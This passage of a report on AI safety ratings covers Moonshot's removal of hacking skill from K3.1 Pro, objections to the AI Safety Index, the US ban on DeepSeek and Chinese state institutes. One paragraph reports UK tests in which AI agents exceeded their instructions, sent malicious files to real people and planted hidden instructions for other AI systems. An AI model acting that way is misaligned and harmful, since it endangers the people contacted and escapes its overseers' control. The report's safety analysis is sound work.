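The model therefore fails about twice as often as it otherwise would, but still succeeds four times out of five. It is also better at hacking than its predecessor, so the removal offset only part of the gain from its other training. A strong programming model can work out a lot about breaking software without having seen examples.

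Someone with enough computing power could also train the missing skill back into the model. This should take more effort than removing a refusal, because the model has to learn the skill rather than just stop refusing. The two scores don't measure how much more effort it would take.

Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard allows an open model to be as dangerous as the best closed model, and the limit rises whenever an American company releases a stronger one. K3.1 Pro is still a counter-example to the view that Chinese developers do only what regulators demand, because Moonshot accepted a lower score on a capability that customers want and published the size of the loss.

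Regulation may still have played a part. About a week before the launch, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of tools that find software flaws. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies often adapt to rules that are still in draft. Moonshot has no grade in the index, which covers only DeepSeek and Z.ai among the newer Chinese start-ups.

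### Objections to the ratings

An index based on public documents favours companies that publish a lot, in forms that its staff and panel recognise. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Some of the index's indicators also suit Western companies better. One is whether a company reports to a G7 process, although China isn't a G7 member, and another is whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice. Two more give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence.

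All four are in the field of information sharing, so their effect can be estimated. If Z.ai had Anthropic's B+ in that field instead of its D, its overall score would rise by roughly 0.4, from 0.88 to about 1.3, level with Meta but still well behind Google DeepMind at 2.01. The bias is real, but it can't explain most of the gap. It probably affects other fields too, since scores for risk assessment and safety frameworks also depend on what companies publish.

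Chinese companies face compulsory checks that most Western companies do not, and these checks have already helped the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba. Regulators test a chatbot before it can enter the model registry, and breaking the rules can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. The panel received a summary of these rules with the evidence, and the index attributes most of the two companies' ratings to Chinese regulation and little to their own leadership.

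But the compulsory checks concentrate on political content, and the index found no binding national rule on the most severe risks. A model can therefore pass every check and still help a user write malware. Chinese regulators may even require answers that the American testers at CAISI treat as a defect, such as agreement with party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points CAISI tested in Chinese, against 7 percent in English.

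The third objection is to the grading standard. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases citing what competitors do. The panel thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Companies without a framework never made such promises, so the Chinese companies' low grades in this field may overstate how differently they would behave from these four in a crisis.

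American models with strong safety documentation have also misbehaved. In tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unwanted actions on the real internet, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Agents contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. The institute had switched off the developers' hacking filters and misconfigured some of the prompts, but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions when they could have done the task as intended.

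These objections reduce the difference between the two groups but don't remove it. An outsider can read Anthropic's framework, notice that the company has weakened it and complain, while DeepSeek has no comparable framework for its users to hold it to.

### The American ban on DeepSeek

The US government, acting on its own assessment, has ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. It published the order, dated 24 July 2026, on 19 October. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. National security systems are exempt because other authorities govern them. Agencies had 60 days from July to ask for an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so the deadline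 passed before the order became public.

The ban extends existing restrictions. The Commerce Department, the Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already limited DeepSeek's use, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

The Department of Homeland Security's main reason for banning DeepSeek is that data typed into its apps could reach China, where the company has servers and the law gives the state wide access. This is a good reason to keep the app off government phones, but it does not apply to a copy of the weights on an isolated American server, which sends nothing to DeepSeek. The department adds that the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws, but the research it cites found weaknesses in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CAISI's hijacking results would have better supported a ban on products built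 on the weights, at least for the older models.

China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology and trade, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. An agency could comply by replacing a DeepSeek model with one from Moonshot or Alibaba, although a September advisory by American security agencies accused both companies of distillation too.

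### State institutes and state-owned companies

The AI Safety Index does not grade public institutes or state-owned companies. It selected companies mainly from a leaderboard of popular models in April 2026, where such organizations rarely appear. The hijacking and jailbreak tests described above also cover only private Chinese developers.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a risk framework with defined thresholds, which Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not, so it would probably rate higher than all three on that measure. It might rate lower on other measures, since it left its own models out of its first tests of dangerous abilities. China Telecom and China Mobile are harder to rate without any such test results for their models.

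Safety ratings of private companies offer some indirect evidence about the institutes' models, because several institutes build on those companies' model weights. These models may inherit weaknesses, but further training can make a model easier or harder to hijack and can unintentionally weaken its refusals. With little effort, the institutes could run the public hijacking tests on their own models before release to measure how vulnerable they are.
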